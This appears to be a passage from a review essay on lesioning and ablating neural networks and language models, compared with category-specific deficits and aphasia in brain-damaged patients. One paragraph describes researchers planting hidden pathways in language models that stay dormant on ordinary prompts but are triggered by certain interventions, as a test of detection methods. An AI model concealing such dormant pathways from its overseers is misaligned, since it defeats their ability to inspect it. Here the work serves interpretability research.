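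However, held-out questions do not solve the problem Juola and Plunkett raised. Their lesions really harmed some kinds of word more than others, and many of these differences would probably reappear with new words. To find out whether such a difference is unusual, researchers have to compare it with the effects of other, equally severe lesions.

### Searching for aphasia in language models

Several recent studies have looked for damage that makes a language model resemble a patient with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small grammatical words. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little and understand others poorly.

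In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) asked a Chinese model to describe a picture that clinicians use to test aphasia. They disabled the most influential 1 per cent of the weights in each of 224 parts of the model and used automatic measures of text similarity to compare its descriptions with those of 51 patients. They linked 16 parts to Broca's aphasia, 5 to Wernicke's and 3 to global aphasia, which impairs almost all language. But the damage they linked to global aphasia made the model produce random symbols, such as "t-000}", which no patient would say. Choosing the most similar group of patients can always produce a match, even when the model's text resembles none of them.

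*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested the method of *Emergent modularity in large language models*, the longer version of this work, on other models. The method's measure classified one model's Cinderella story as Broca's aphasia even though the model was undamaged. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, and added a class for "model scrambles", such as endless repetition and stray brackets.

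They used this classifier to guide a search through attention heads. The search first disabled each head alone and ranked the heads by the probability the classifier then assigned to the chosen type of aphasia. It then disabled heads together, adding them in that order until the probability passed 50 per cent, and restored any that did not need to be disabled. The search succeeded in 38 of the 42 combinations of seven models, two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich) and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). With 101 heads disabled, one model's Cinderella story became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the lesioned models' answers.

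Despite this result, further tests make it unlikely that different heads support different parts of language. When the researchers extended the search to 11 models, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model and task shared a median of 54 per cent of the smaller lesion's heads. In total they shared 517 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance. Some of this overlap came from heads that had no effect alone, which the search added in the same order each time, but the overlap remained well above chance without them.

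More seriously, the type of aphasia that the search found on one answer almost never appeared in answers to other prompts. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts that the search had not used. The lesions did cause general damage. Across all the successful lesions, the median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4.

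An insensitive classifier cannot easily explain this failure. The researchers also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to an intact model's activity. They used the average difference between the model's activity on patients' transcripts and its activity on healthy speakers' transcripts. On new prompts, the classifier detected the intended type in 67 of 153 answers from steered models, compared with 1 of 139 answers from the same models with lesions.

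The search could try up to 15,000 answers while removing unnecessary heads from a lesion, and each lesion needed only one answer that the classifier accepted. Some of the accepted answers look doubtful. One model, asked how to make a sandwich, replied "You have to ask for it!", which the classifier labelled as Broca's aphasia although the sentence is grammatical. Nearly every head in a finished lesion was necessary, but this is uninformative because the search had already removed the unnecessary ones.

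### Matching individual patients

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, report a much closer match. They compared 278 stroke patients with a model that can name pictures, using a standard test of 175 pictures. The test sorts responses into seven categories, including correct names, related words, invented words and no response. The researchers damaged one layer of the model at a time by adding random noise to its weights, and varied the layer, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise. They ran each of the resulting 4,000 settings with 50 different sets of random noise.

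For each patient, they then chose the best of these 200,000 results. For 97.8 per cent of patients, the chosen result matched in at least six of the seven categories, and for 79.5 per cent it matched in all seven. Counts matched if they differed by no more than a tolerance based on how much patients' scores vary between two tests.

A close match is not surprising with so many results to choose from. Yang and colleagues therefore made artificial profiles that kept the model's range of scores in each category but removed the relations between categories. When they drew only five profiles at a time, the model's real profiles matched 34.9 per cent of patients in at least six categories, and the artificial ones matched 25.8 per cent. This is evidence that the model's errors combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but it is much weaker than the figure of 97.8 per cent would be if taken alone.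 When a match required only five categories, the real profiles did no better than the artificial ones.

A stronger test would be to choose the damage using half of the pictures and then predict the patient's errors on the other half. Predicting the patient's performance on a different language test would be better still.

The most informative result may be an error that the model rarely made. Some patients often replace a word with another real word that sounds similar, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". Among patients who mainly make this error, it accounts for about 38 per cent of responses. In the model it averaged at most about 8 per cent, even in the most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model does not organise words by sound. When such a broad search rarely produces an error common in patients, the two systems probably differ in some relevant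 way.

### Damaging every part in turn

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged seven kinds of weight matrix across the layers of five models, each with about 1 billion weights, without choosing lesions for their symptoms. They set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in the damaged matrices to zero. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs. Another language model labelled the symptoms in these outputs and in 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

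All the symptoms they looked for appeared in the damaged models, but in very different proportions. The table gives the percentage of samples with each symptom.

| Symptom | Human speech | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2 | 14.4 |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Empty speech | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| Repetition loops | 10.9 | 43.4 |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6 | 39.4 |

Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model samples. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template for a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model samples did.

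These averages include many lesions that did little harm, especially in the later layers, whereas most of the human speakers had a diagnosed disorder. This could explain why the models had fewer symptoms of some kinds, but not why they had four times as many repetition loops. The loops may partly reflect how the models generated text. Roll and colleagues always took the most probable next word and did not penalise repetition, a method they acknowledge can amplify loops. The head-search study did penalise repetition.

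Roll and colleagues also found lesions whose symptoms resembled those of patients, at least in relative terms, when they deliberately selected for them. A few lesions can resemble a syndrome even if most do not, so their results are compatible with earlier reports of human-like damage. These reports include *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), which disabled specialised sub-networks called experts, and *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026).

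### What a search can establish

A lesion found by searching for a symptom shows that the damaged model can produce that symptom. This refutes any claim that it cannot, just as patient K.F. was enough to challenge a theory of memory. Researchers can then test the same lesion on new prompts. The search alone cannot show that the symptom is a typical result of damage, or that the disabled parts normally carry out the task the model now fails.

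Researchers can make such a result much easier to judge by reporting how many lesions they tried and how they chose among them. They can also repeat the whole search with a meaningless target. In a study of animals and tools, they could shuffle the questions into two mixed lists and search just as hard for components that affect one list more than the other. If this search finds differences as large as the original ones, the original finding is no evidence of specialisation.

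## Choosing how to damage the system

Herpes encephalitis and semantic dementia both damage the front of the temporal lobes, but they tend to affect knowledge differently. Herpes encephalitis, which J.B.R. survived, often impairs knowledge of living things most. In semantic dementia these regions gradually waste away, and patients usually lose knowledge of all categories alike. Only one of 30 such patients tested with proper controls did worse with living things. If both diseases damage much the same region, location alone may not explain the difference.

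Lambon Ralph and colleagues suspected that the kind of damage mattered too. They compared seven patients who had had encephalitis with seven who had semantic dementia, chosen so that the two groups were about equally good at matching spoken names to pictures (90 per cent correct after encephalitis, 86 per cent in semantic dementia). The patients then named pictures of equally familiar living things and man-made objects. The table gives the mean percentages correct.

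| Naming test | Encephalitis, living things | Encephalitis, objects | Dementia, living things | Dementia, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 matched pairs | 72 | 93 | 48 | 44 |
| 30 matched pairs | 61 | 83 | 45 | 40 |
| Specific names, such as "kingfisher" | 28 | 34 | 26 | 27 |

On the test with 30 pairs, six of the seven encephalitis patients did significantly worse with animals. Only four of the dementia patients took this test. None did significantly worse with animals, and one did significantly better.

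### One hub, two kinds of damage

According to the hub-and-spoke model, the brain areas for sight, language, action and so on (the spokes) exchange information through a single hub in the front of the temporal lobes, which serves every category. Lambon Ralph and colleagues' network, trained on invented living things and objects, is a small version of this model, with its middle layer as the hub. When the network receives a thing's visual features, activity passes back and forth through the hub until it settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. The researchers then check which name is active.

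The researchers damaged the hub's connections in two ways. To imitate semantic dementia, they cut a random share of the connections by setting their weights to zero. To imitate encephalitis, they added a random positive or negative number to each weight. The two kinds of damage have no common scale of severity, so they chose the amounts of damage that made the network match names to pictures about as well as each patient did. Cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and objects equally, while adding random numbers impaired the naming of animals more, with a gap about as large as the patients'.

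The proposed explanation depends on how close together the attractors are. Different kinds of animal have similar patterns in the hub, so a small random change can turn one into another. The patterns for different kinds of object are further apart, so the same change does less harm. Cutting connections also weakens the signals. Weak activity for an animal may still settle on some animal's attractor, because these form one large cluster, but weak activity for an object may reach no attractor at all. Cutting connections therefore makes the network fail on both categories, though for different reasons.

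The researchers had chosen noise because they expected it to impair knowledge of animals most, so the match with encephalitis was weak evidence by itself. They therefore tested three predictions. The first was that dementia patients would name fewer things than encephalitis patients who understood equally well, though this was already visible in the naming scores. The second was that encephalitis patients would more often give the name of a similar thing, such as "dog" for a fox, while dementia patients would more often say only "animal" or nothing. The patients' errors fitted this second prediction.

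The third prediction was that the encephalitis patients' advantage with objects would disappear when they had to give specific names, such as "Rolls-Royce" instead of "car", because makes of car resemble one another about as closely as breeds of dog do. The advantage shrank to six points and was no longer significant. However, the test had only 14 items per category, and five of the seven patients still named a larger share of the objects. The result suggests that the category effect became smaller, but it is weak evidence that the effect disappeared.

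The contrast between the diseases has other possible explanations. Encephalitis reaches further towards the middle of the brain and often damages the frontal lobes. It also strikes once, and these patients had at least 18 months to recover, while semantic dementia keeps getting worse.

### A replication that reversed the result

Most people who built connectionist models assumed that the form of damage was a technical detail. Plaut and Shallice, and later Bullinaria and Chater, had found that several forms had much the same effect. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, examined this assumption. They distinguished five forms, where *w* is a weight, *a* is a unit's activity and ε is a random number:

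- cutting connections: *w* becomes 0 with probability *q*
- noisy weights: *w* becomes *w* + ε
- removing units: all the outgoing weights of a unit become 0 with probability *q*
- noisy activity: *a* becomes *a* + ε at each step
- scaling weights: every *w* becomes *s* × *w*, with *s* between 0 and 1.

Guest and her colleagues applied all of these except noisy activity to the hub-and-spoke network, using two sets of training items. One set came with a public version of the model. They generated the other from a template that Rogers and colleagues had published in 2004 with the first description of the model. Each set had 48 items with 216 possible features. They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network ten times at each severity.

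They then plotted naming accuracy against severity and measured the area between the curves for objects and animals. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for this area, which is positive when object names survived better and negative when animal names did.

| Damage | Public training set | Training set from the 2004 template |
|---|---|---|
| Cut connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
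| Noisy weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Removed units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaled weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The public set reproduced the 2007 result, with cut connections affecting both categories equally and noise affecting animals more. With the template set, cutting connections harmed objects more, which matches the pattern in V.E.R. and Y.O.T. rather than semantic dementia. Guest and her colleagues generated the template set twenty times to check that their results did not come from an unusual sample. The results for cut connections and noisy weights generally held, while those for removed units and scaled weights were less clear. The simulation of encephalitis therefore seems more robust than that of semantic dementia.

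In both training sets, animals resemble one another more than objects do and have more features. The gap in features is larger in the public set, where birds and mammals have about 42 each, than in the template set, where they have about 36. Objects have about 25 in both. When the researchers gave the template animals roughly as many features as the public ones, the network behaved as it had with the public set. They concluded that when connections are cut, the number of features and the resemblance between items have opposite effects on how well animal names survive. An equal loss in both categories appears only when the two effects balance. The hub-and-spoke account of semantic dementia thus depends on a balance in what people have learned, as well as on the kind of damage.

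Guest and colleagues also doubted that cutting connections weakens signals, because about half of the trained weights were negative and cutting those removes inhibition. This objection seems too strong. Cutting each connection with probability *q* multiplies the expected input from other units by 1 − *q*, whatever the signs of the weights, so on average it has the same effect as scaling. But scaling weakens signals without adding randomness, so it should then have produced the equal loss most clearly, and with the public set it harmed animals slightly more.

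### Coffee and tea

The form of damage made much less difference in a second network, which Botvinick and Plaut had trained to make coffee in 37 steps and tea in 20. The network models patients who leave out or misplace steps in everyday tasks after brain damage. At each step it receives a copy of its previous internal state, which it uses to track its place in the task.

Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies of the network and applied all five forms of damage. Four of the five had the same effects. Most errors came between subtasks, for example after the sugar and before the cream. With mild damage, the network tended to skip whole subtasks when making coffee and to insert wrong ones when making tea. Heavier damage disrupted the steps within a subtask. The fifth form, scaling the weights, caused no errors in coffee making until the weights fell below 88 per cent of their original size,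 or in tea making until they fell below 49 per cent. Below those levels, the network only left things out.

The difference between coffee and tea also comes from the training set. The network was trained on only two tasks, and its errors were mostly slips from one into the other. Tea in this simulation has no cream, so a slip from coffee into tea omits the cream and a slip from tea into coffee adds it. A network trained on many more tasks might make quite different errors.

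The form of damage mattered in one network and hardly at all in the other, which nobody could have predicted from their designs. Guest and colleagues recommend varying the damage, the training items and the design separately to find out which produces a result. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, but varying the damage is easy.

### What to put in place of a component

Researchers who ablate language models usually change a component's activity, not its weights. The notation *A*(*x*) means the output of component *A* on input *x*. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares most of the common methods, which are suited to different questions.

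| Method | Change | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | *A*(*x*) becomes 0 | Does the model need this output at all? |
| Mean ablation | *A*(*x*) becomes the average of *A* over a reference set of inputs | Does the model need the output to vary from input to input? |
| Resampling | *A*(*x*) becomes *A*(*x*′), where *x*′ is a random other input | Does the output have to belong to this input? |
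| Paired input | *A*(*x*) becomes *A*(*x*\*), where *x*\* differs from *x* in one chosen respect | Does the model need what the output carries about that respect? |
| Noise | *A*(*x*) becomes *A*(*x*) + ε | How exact does the output have to be? |
| Weight masking | each weight of *A* becomes 0 with probability *q* | How much of the component can the model lose? |

Setting a component's activity to zero is arbitrary, because some components never output anything near zero. Setting weights to zero is less arbitrary, because their average is usually close to zero. Roll and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced masked weights with the average of the whole matrix.

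The effect of mean ablation depends on the reference set used to compute the average. Suppose a component only signals whether a question is about an animal. If the researcher averages its output over animal questions alone, the average still contains that signal, and the ablation will seem to do no harm. A study that compares categories should average over questions from all of them.

Swapping activity between paired inputs leaves whatever the two inputs share unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for example, both code prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping could not reveal the components that copy the name.

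Noise leaves part of the original information in the output, so a model that still does well may be using what remains. Researchers can grade the damage by varying the amount of noise or the share of masked weights, or, with any replacement, by mixing the old output with the new one. Graded damage shows whether an ability declines steadily or collapses at some point. Yang and colleagues added noise to the weights of a picture-naming model and found that this matched patients' errors better than two all-or-nothing forms of damage. The results also depended less on which units they happened to pick, varying by 5.3 per cent of their average with noise and 23.6 per cent with zeroing.

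### One neuron, two opposite deficits

Zero and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a model classifies 50 tools and 50 animals. One neuron outputs 8 for every tool and 0 for every animal, so its mean output is 4. The model's score for "tool" minus its score for "animal" equals the neuron's output minus 3, and the model answers "tool" when this difference is positive.

| | Difference, tools | Difference, animals | Tools correct (%) | Animals correct (%) |
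|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | −3 | 100 | 100 |
| Zero ablation | −3 | −3 | 0 | 100 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

After either ablation, the model can no longer tell tools from animals. It gives the same answer every time, and the inserted number determines which. A researcher who used zero ablation would wrongly conclude that the neuron is specialised for tools, and one who used mean ablation would wrongly conclude that it is specialised for animals. The mean also depends on the mixture of questions. With 75 animals and 25 tools, the mean would be 2, the difference would be −1 for every question, and mean ablation would produce the same answers as zero ablation.

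### Unfamiliar states and optimal ablation

Li and Janson describe two ways an ablation can do harm. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to study. But the value inserted in its place may also act as false information, which they call spoofing. The model may treat the input as a different one, or the inserted value may conflict with the rest of the model's activity and put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. The model has not been trained to produce sensible outputs in such a state.

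Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to insert the constant that does the least harm:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average over *x* of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two are. The researcher finds *a*\* by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps, much as in training. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra harm from using a constant other than *a*\* must come from spoofing.

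In the example of tools and animals, *a*\* is about 3.1 if the model turns score differences into probabilities in the usual way. The ablated model then gives "tool" a probability of about 52 per cent on every question, which is sensible for a model that can't distinguish tools from animals. Counting only the most probable answers would still give scores of 100 per cent on tools and 0 on animals, so it is important to look at the probabilities too.

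Li and Janson tested their method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11 per cent as much harm as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. This suggests that most of the harm the older methods measured came from spoofing.

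Optimal ablation can miss what a component does, because the constant that replaces the component's output can restore anything the component contributes equally to every question in the test. For example, a component that makes the model answer with a name would look useless on a test where every answer is a name. In a comparison of categories, the researcher should fit one constant to both categories together, since separate constants would restore the difference between them.

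Setting components to values they often take can still produce a state that never occurs in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using an example in which the joint activity of two neurons always stays within a circle of radius 1 around its average. Measured from that average, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. This combination never occurs normally, even though each value does. Resampling a single neuron can have this effect.

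Grant and colleagues call such a state harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether the two kinds can be told apart. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them. Measuring how far the altered state was from ordinary ones did not help identify these interventions. On one of the two tasks, they tended to produce states closer to ordinary ones than the other interventions did.

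Looking further downstream worked better. The researchers held each later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary prompts and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This check usually exposed a planted pathway if it pushed single neurons out of their range, but often failed if only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30 per cent on one task, but only for a search barred from the directions in which activity normally varies most. These interventions were meant to change an answer, not remove an ability, so the rates may differ for ablation. But the same check would be easy to apply to a deficit.

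### Where the choice changes the conclusion

In some real models, the result depends on whether activations are set to zero or to their mean. Language models contain a few activations that are far larger than all the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting them to zero made one model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) infinite and left its average accuracy on a set of tests at 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their mean gave a perplexity of 5.47 and an accuracy of 68.94 per cent. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being large, but hardly on their varying. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) treats this pattern as a sign that such an activation works like a constant.

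*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on neurons that matter for grammar in seven models. In five of them, the losses under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988, because average activity in these models is so close to zero that both methods insert almost the same number. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.54. A researcher can therefore check the average activity beforehand to see whether the choice of method is likely to matter.

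Changing the ablation method often changes the size of a result but not its direction. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the 0.1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to language tasks in a model with 32 billion weights. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points with paired inputs, 8.5 with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation, while accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point each time. All three methods suggest that the neurons matter mainly for language, but the largest loss was about three times the smallest. Two studies of the same neurons could therefore seem to disagree only because they used different methods.

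Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran all their main experiments with both zero and mean ablation. They studied circuits, the sets of components that matter most for a task, and measured how much more performance on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's. For circuits of neurons, this gap averaged 29 points under zero ablation and 36 under mean ablation. For circuits of attention heads and whole layers, it was close to zero under both when they used their main method of finding circuits. Their conclusion that neuron circuits are specific to a task, while circuits of heads and layers mostly are not, therefore holds under both kinds of ablation.

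Researchers also replace nearly the whole model, keeping only a small set of components to test whether that set is enough for a prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, kept eight components of a small language model, set all the others at the same position in the text to zero, and still got the same prediction. The result of such a test can depend on the replacement values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that a circuit already known for sentences like the one about Mary and John reproduced less of the intact model's performance when the other components took their values from other sentences than when they took averages. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits with 1,000 connections between components for the same kind of sentence. The remaining error was 62 per cent lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and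 88 per cent lower than with resampling.

A researcher who claims that a component matters more for animals than for tools could reasonably be expected to test the claim with at least two ablation methods, such as replacing the component's activation with zero and with its mean over both categories, at levels that do about equal harm overall. If the category that suffers more changes with the method, as it did in the example, the result reflects the inserted value rather than the component's role.

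## Measuring the loss against a control

A patient who names 60 per cent of pictured animals and 80 per cent of pictured tools has an animal-specific deficit only if healthy people don't show a similar gap on the same pictures. Many researchers never checked whether they do. In *Illusions of Normality*, Laws (2005) reviewed 33 case studies of category-specific naming. In 22 of them, the investigators established the deficit by comparing the patient's own scores on living and nonliving things. Only seven studies used healthy people's scores in the analysis. Another six tested healthy people but left their scores out.

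Laws described three hypothetical patients whom this practice would misclassify. The percentages in the table are invented to match his descriptions, and healthy people's scores are assumed to have a standard deviation of 10 points in every case. The patients took different tests, so their controls differ too.

| Patient | Patient: living, objects | Controls: living, objects | Apparent deficit | Deficit relative to controls |
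|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55, 55 | 80, 60 | none | living things |
| 2 | 70, 50 | 80, 60 | objects | none |
| 3 | 60, 50 | 85, 55 | objects | living things |

Patient 1 scores the same on living things and objects, but is 2.5 standard deviations below the healthy average on living things and only 0.5 below on objects. Patient 2 has a gap of 20 points between the two categories, but healthy people have the same gap. Patient 3 seems to have trouble with objects, but only the score on living things is unusual compared with healthy people's scores.

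Comparing a patient's raw scores with each other, instead of with a control group's, can also produce a false double dissociation. Suppose healthy people name 90 per cent of living things and 55 per cent of objects. One patient names 40 per cent of living things and 55 per cent of objects, and another names 65 per cent and 50 per cent. Both patients are far below normal on living things and close to normal on objects, even though their raw scores make them look like opposites.

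### Whether any published case survives

Laws found fault with all seven studies that had used controls. In three, the controls differed from the patient in age, sex or background. Patient S.M., for example, was over 80, and the controls were undergraduates. A fourth study did not publish its controls' scores. In a fifth, the controls scored near the maximum and played no part in the comparison. A sixth contradicted an earlier study of the same patient. The seventh had ten suitable controls, but they named 96 per cent of the items in both categories, which made it difficult to tell whether one category was harder. Laws doubted that anyone had yet convincingly demonstrated a double dissociation between living and nonliving things, though he did not deny that category-specific deficits exist.

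In one of the replies published with his article, Sartori and Lombardi (2005) agreed and applied the argument to J.J. and P.S., two patients whom Hillis and Caramazza had tested on the same pictures in 1991. The patients showed opposite deficits, which no property of the pictures or concepts could easily explain, so the pair had been one of the best arguments for separate brain systems. But neither patient had a control group, and Sartori and Lombardi thought the evidence too weak to decide between theories.

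This seems too cautious. J.J. named 42 of 46 animals but only 12 of 98 other things, a gap of 79 percentage points. P.S. named 21 of 58 living things and 77 of 86 nonliving ones, a gap of 53 points in the other direction. For both patients to have the same underlying deficit, healthy people would need a gap in the same direction as one patient's, and larger. The control scores that Laws collected differ by at most 20 points. Controls would still help show whether J.J.'s knowledge of animals was normal or only less impaired, but they could hardly change the direction of either deficit.

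Marshall and Gurd argued in another reply that extreme cases need no controls, because no healthy person draws a clock face with only the numbers from 12 to 6. Laws answered that such errors differ in kind from normal behaviour, while category deficits differ only in degree. But a difference in degree can also be so large that no control group is needed, as J.B.R.'s surely was. Laws's criticism applies most strongly to smaller gaps.

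### One patient and a few controls

When researchers did use controls, they often converted the patient's score to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations it lies from the controls' average, and looked up how rare that *z*-score is in a normal distribution. This method treats the controls' average and spread as those of the whole healthy population. Caramazza and Shelton, for example, used *z*-scores to compare their patient E.W. with five controls, who give only a rough idea of how much healthy people vary.

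Crawford and Howell introduced a better test to neuropsychology in 1998, and Crawford and Garthwaite later developed it further. For a patient's score *x* and *n* controls with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the simplest version is

*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1) / *n*))

The researcher compares the result with a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root allows for error in the controls' average, and the *t* distribution allows for error in their standard deviation, which small samples often underestimate.

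Suppose five controls average 75 per cent with a standard deviation of 8, and the patient scores 57. The *z*-score is −2.25, which suggests that only 1.2 per cent of healthy people would score lower. Correcting for the small number of controls gives *t* = −2.05 and raises the estimate to 5.5 per cent, so the score no longer meets the usual 5 per cent standard for a deficit.

A dissociation also requires an unusual gap between two scores. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the patient's *z*-scores on the two tests, and *r* is the correlation between the tests among the controls, an early version of this second test is

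*t* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √((2 − 2*r*) × (*n* + 1) / *n*)

The correlation between the two tests matters because even a modest gap between someone's scores is unusual when healthy people who do well on one test nearly always do well on the other.

This version produced too many false positives, so Crawford and Garthwaite revised it. The revised test still produced too many for patients who did extremely badly on both tasks. In simulations of patients who scored about eight standard deviations below average on both but had no true dissociation, it reported a dissociation up to 35 per cent of the time. Crawford and Garthwaite then developed a Bayesian version, partly to deal with this problem.

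Testing more controls gives a better estimate of how much healthy people vary, but doesn't reduce that variation. A patient with a small deficit may therefore score within the normal range however many controls the researcher tests.

### Controls who make almost no mistakes

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so near the maximum that real differences in difficulty or ability don't show. Laws and three colleagues showed how much this can matter by testing 18 people with Alzheimer's disease and 22 healthy older people on two sets of pictures. The healthy people named about 96 per cent of the first set, which was 64 simple line drawings. Compared with these controls, six patients had a significantly greater loss for living things and none for objects. The controls named only about 75 per cent of the second set, which was 120 colour pictures of increasing difficulty. On this set, ten patients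 had a greater loss for objects and none for living things.

The researchers had also switched from *z*-scores to Crawford's tests, but this does not explain the reversal, because *z*-scores gave 14 object deficits on the second set. They concluded that easy pictures exaggerate deficits for living things and hide deficits for objects. This might partly explain why published deficits for living things outnumber those for objects by about five to one. Laws and Sartori (2005) suggest that it also explains some of the disagreement among studies of Alzheimer's disease.

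The exaggeration comes from the controls' standard deviation. When healthy people score near the maximum, their scores have little room to vary, so the standard deviation is small and a given loss amounts to more standard deviations. On the line drawings, the healthy people's scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 points for living things and 7.2 for objects. A patient who scored 30 points below average on both would be about seven standard deviations below on living things and about four on objects, and would seem to have a specific deficit for living things.

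But the harder pictures had the opposite imbalance. Healthy women named about 46 of the 60 pictures in each category, with standard deviations of 5.9 pictures for living things and 3.4 for objects. Patient A.O. named three living things and six objects, but the analysis classified her as worse with objects because she was 11.7 standard deviations below average on objects and 7.4 below on living things. Even a woman who named 12 pictures in each category would have met the study's standard for an object deficit.

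The second result is therefore no more trustworthy than the first, although Laws and his colleagues preferred it. They advised caution about A.O. and three other patients who scored near zero. In both sets of pictures, the patients seemed worse at the category on which healthy people's scores varied less. The study shows that the choice of pictures can reverse the result, but it does not establish which category these patients had lost.

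In their reply to Laws, Capitani and Laiacona worried that harder pictures would push patients' scores towards zero. This was reasonable, since the patients named only 23 per cent of the harder set. Capitani and Laiacona preferred to test older healthy people, who make more mistakes, but Laws pointed out that their own 60 older volunteers still scored near the maximum. The best test probably has moderately difficult items on which healthy people's scores are similar, and vary about equally, in both categories.

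### Points, proportions and log-odds

Researchers who ablate a network know exactly how much accuracy it loses in each category, but they still have to decide how to compare losses from different starting levels. For example, an ablation might lower accuracy on animals from 95 to 85 per cent and on tools from 70 to 50 per cent.

| Measure of loss | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 20 |
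| Share of correct answers lost | 11% | 29% |
| Log-odds | 1.21 | 0.85 |

The log-odds of a proportion *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls more for tools by the first two measures, but more for animals in log-odds. Errors on animals have tripled, from 5 to 15 per cent, while errors on tools have not quite doubled.

The right measure depends on how the ablation does harm. If it destroys answers at random, however secure they were, the share of correct answers lost is the natural choice, and Juola and Plunkett used it for their damaged networks. If it lowers the model's margin for the right answer by the same amount on every question, log-odds will usually be more accurate, because a fixed reduction changes few answers when most margins are large. Researchers rarely know in advance which kind of harm an ablation will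 do.

Some results do not depend on the choice of scale. If accuracy falls from 95 to 50 per cent on animals and from 70 to 65 per cent on tools, the loss is larger for animals on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, because animals started higher and finished lower. If both categories start at the same accuracy, the one that finishes lower has lost more on any such scale, which is a good reason to match items on the intact model's performance.

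Recording the margin also helps, because a model can lose much of it without giving any wrong answers. Accuracy would then show no loss, as it does with healthy people who score at ceiling.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy by class

Two early studies of image-recognition networks seemed to disagree because they measured the loss differently. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. They removed units and measured accuracy across all classes. A unit's selectivity for a class did not predict well how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed, and they suggested that networks might not need selective units to perform well.

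Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy class by class. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. But removing a single unit could badly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted this damage well.

The two results are compatible. If a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so overall accuracy barely reflects the sort of loss that J.B.R. had. But when each class is measured separately, the worst-affected of the 1,000 will usually show some loss by chance. Researchers should compare that loss with the loss in the worst-affected class after removing other units.

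Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, later changed how selective the units became during training. Reducing selectivity to 40 per cent of its usual level in one network did not lower its accuracy, and reducing it in another improved accuracy by over 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks they tried. So networks can learn to recognise classes without very selective units, but a network that has such units may still depend on them. An ablation tests only whether a particular trained network depends on its units.

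### What a random ablation should match

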